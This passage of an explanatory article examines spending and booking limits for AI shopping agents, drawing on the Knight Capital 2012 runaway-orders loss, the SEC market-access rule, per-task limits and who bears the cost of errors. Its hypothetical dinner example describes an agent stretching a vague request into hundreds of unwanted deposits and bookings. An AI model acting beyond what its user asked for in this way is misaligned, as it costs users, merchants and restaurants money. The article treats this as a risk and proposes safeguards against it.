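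AP2's records could even count against the user. Suppose the agent turns a request for "somewhere good for dinner" into a mandate for any number of deposits of up to $50 each, and the user approves it without reading it. The signed record would show that the user agreed to every deposit. Luitel proposes keeping the original request with the structured limits so that an investigator could compare the two.

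Luitel also suggests giving every request in a task the same reference number. The number is meant to link the records after a dispute, but it would work equally well for enforcing a limit. If a payment provider received a second dinner deposit with the same task reference, it could stop the payment, even if the request came from another sub-agent and the deposit was for another restaurant.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

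Runaway automated orders were a problem in stock markets long before AI agents could make purchases. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its software kept sending unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and the new system's orders switched it on. That function had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete. Years earlier, however, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the function no longer received the count and kept sending orders. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

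Much as in the dinner example, each trade was ordinary, and the failure was that nothing compared what the software had done with what the customer wanted. The average loss was about $115 a trade, slightly less than one no-show fee for a party of six.

The account that collected Knight's unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, which might have helped if it had been connected to the software that sent the orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about a second. The system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

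The SEC had already adopted a rule against this in 2010. Its market-access rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that are too large, whether singly or over a short period, or that look like duplicates. The broker, not the customer, must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

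The rule is a useful model for AI agents because it combines most of the limits described above and makes the firm that provides market access responsible for applying them. For shopping, the nearest equivalent to that firm is the payment provider or the company that runs the agent. But the loss happened even though the rule was in force. A limit that exists only in a settings page or a policy document won't stop an agent, so developers should test their limits by deliberately making an agent try to exceed them.

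The comparison is limited because Knight was a regulated firm with professional staff and bore most of the loss itself. Also, all the actions covered by the SEC's rule involve money, but restaurant bookings often don't.

### Limits and legitimate bulk work

Some users do want hundreds of actions. The dinner bucket would take 237 hours, or almost ten days, to let through the couple's 240 wedding invitations. A company may place thousands of orders a day. If limits regularly hold up such work, people will switch them off.

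The market-access rule requires limits but doesn't fix the numbers, which each broker is expected to set to suit the customer. Knight's normal business accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, so any order limit low enough for a small investor would have shut it down.

An agent could do the same for each task. When the couple approve the guest list, the software raises the limit to 240 invitations, one for each name, and leaves the limits on bookings and purchases unchanged. A duplicate invitation would still exceed the limit. The higher limit should lapse when the task ends. Otherwise, a user who has to raise it every week may set it very high and forget about it, much as people approve prompts out of fatigue.

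A low limit should cause little trouble for ordinary requests. In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 human assistants, a cap of three would have interrupted only one. Real data might be less clear-cut, but a developer could use reservation companies' records to set the cap.

A mistaken block also usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. A user who wanted a fourth table needs perhaps ten seconds to approve a higher limit, whereas an unwanted booking could lead to a $120 fee. This reasoning is weaker for urgent work. An agent rebooking 200 stranded passengers shouldn't have to stop after three, so its operator needs to set a suitable limit before the emergency.

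### Who pays when limits fail

Initially, the user usually pays. Painter, who runs a company that sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told Kiplinger that "if you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility". His claim fits the US rules on electronic transfers, but it fits those on credit cards less clearly.

Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against mistaken purchases by AI. The protection applies only to specified agents, so it may well not cover someone who gives a card number to a program like OpenClaw. It is also unclear whether a no-show fee would count as a mistaken purchase.

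If a customer wins a dispute, the merchant may bear the cost. Under the delegated payment system, OpenAI is not the seller, and the merchant and its payment company remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint). The merchant could lose money on an order it processed correctly because an agent it doesn't control made a mistake.

The developer often has the least to pay. Morgan Lewis notes that consumer terms for AI booking services often limit liability to the amount the customer paid for the service. If the invented diner paid $20 for the assistant, such a clause would leave others to pay at least $7,180 of the $7,200 bill. The clause may not be enforceable everywhere. The law firm also says that companies' contracts with each other should state who is responsible for errors such as duplicate reservations, and for refunds and chargebacks.

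Business customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a person who clicks "I agree" on a shopping assistant's terms has no such bargaining power. An article in the National Law Review argues that vendors shouldn't market agents as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for their unauthorised actions.

New legislation could improve the evidence before it settles who pays. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, according to Luitel. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's permission. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. NIST's early work focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents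 for later.

These arrangements mostly concern money charged to a card. The restaurants with the 179 free tables in the dinner example charged nothing, so they have no payment to keep or defend in a dispute. At $150 a table, they would lose $26,850, more than three times the user's bill.
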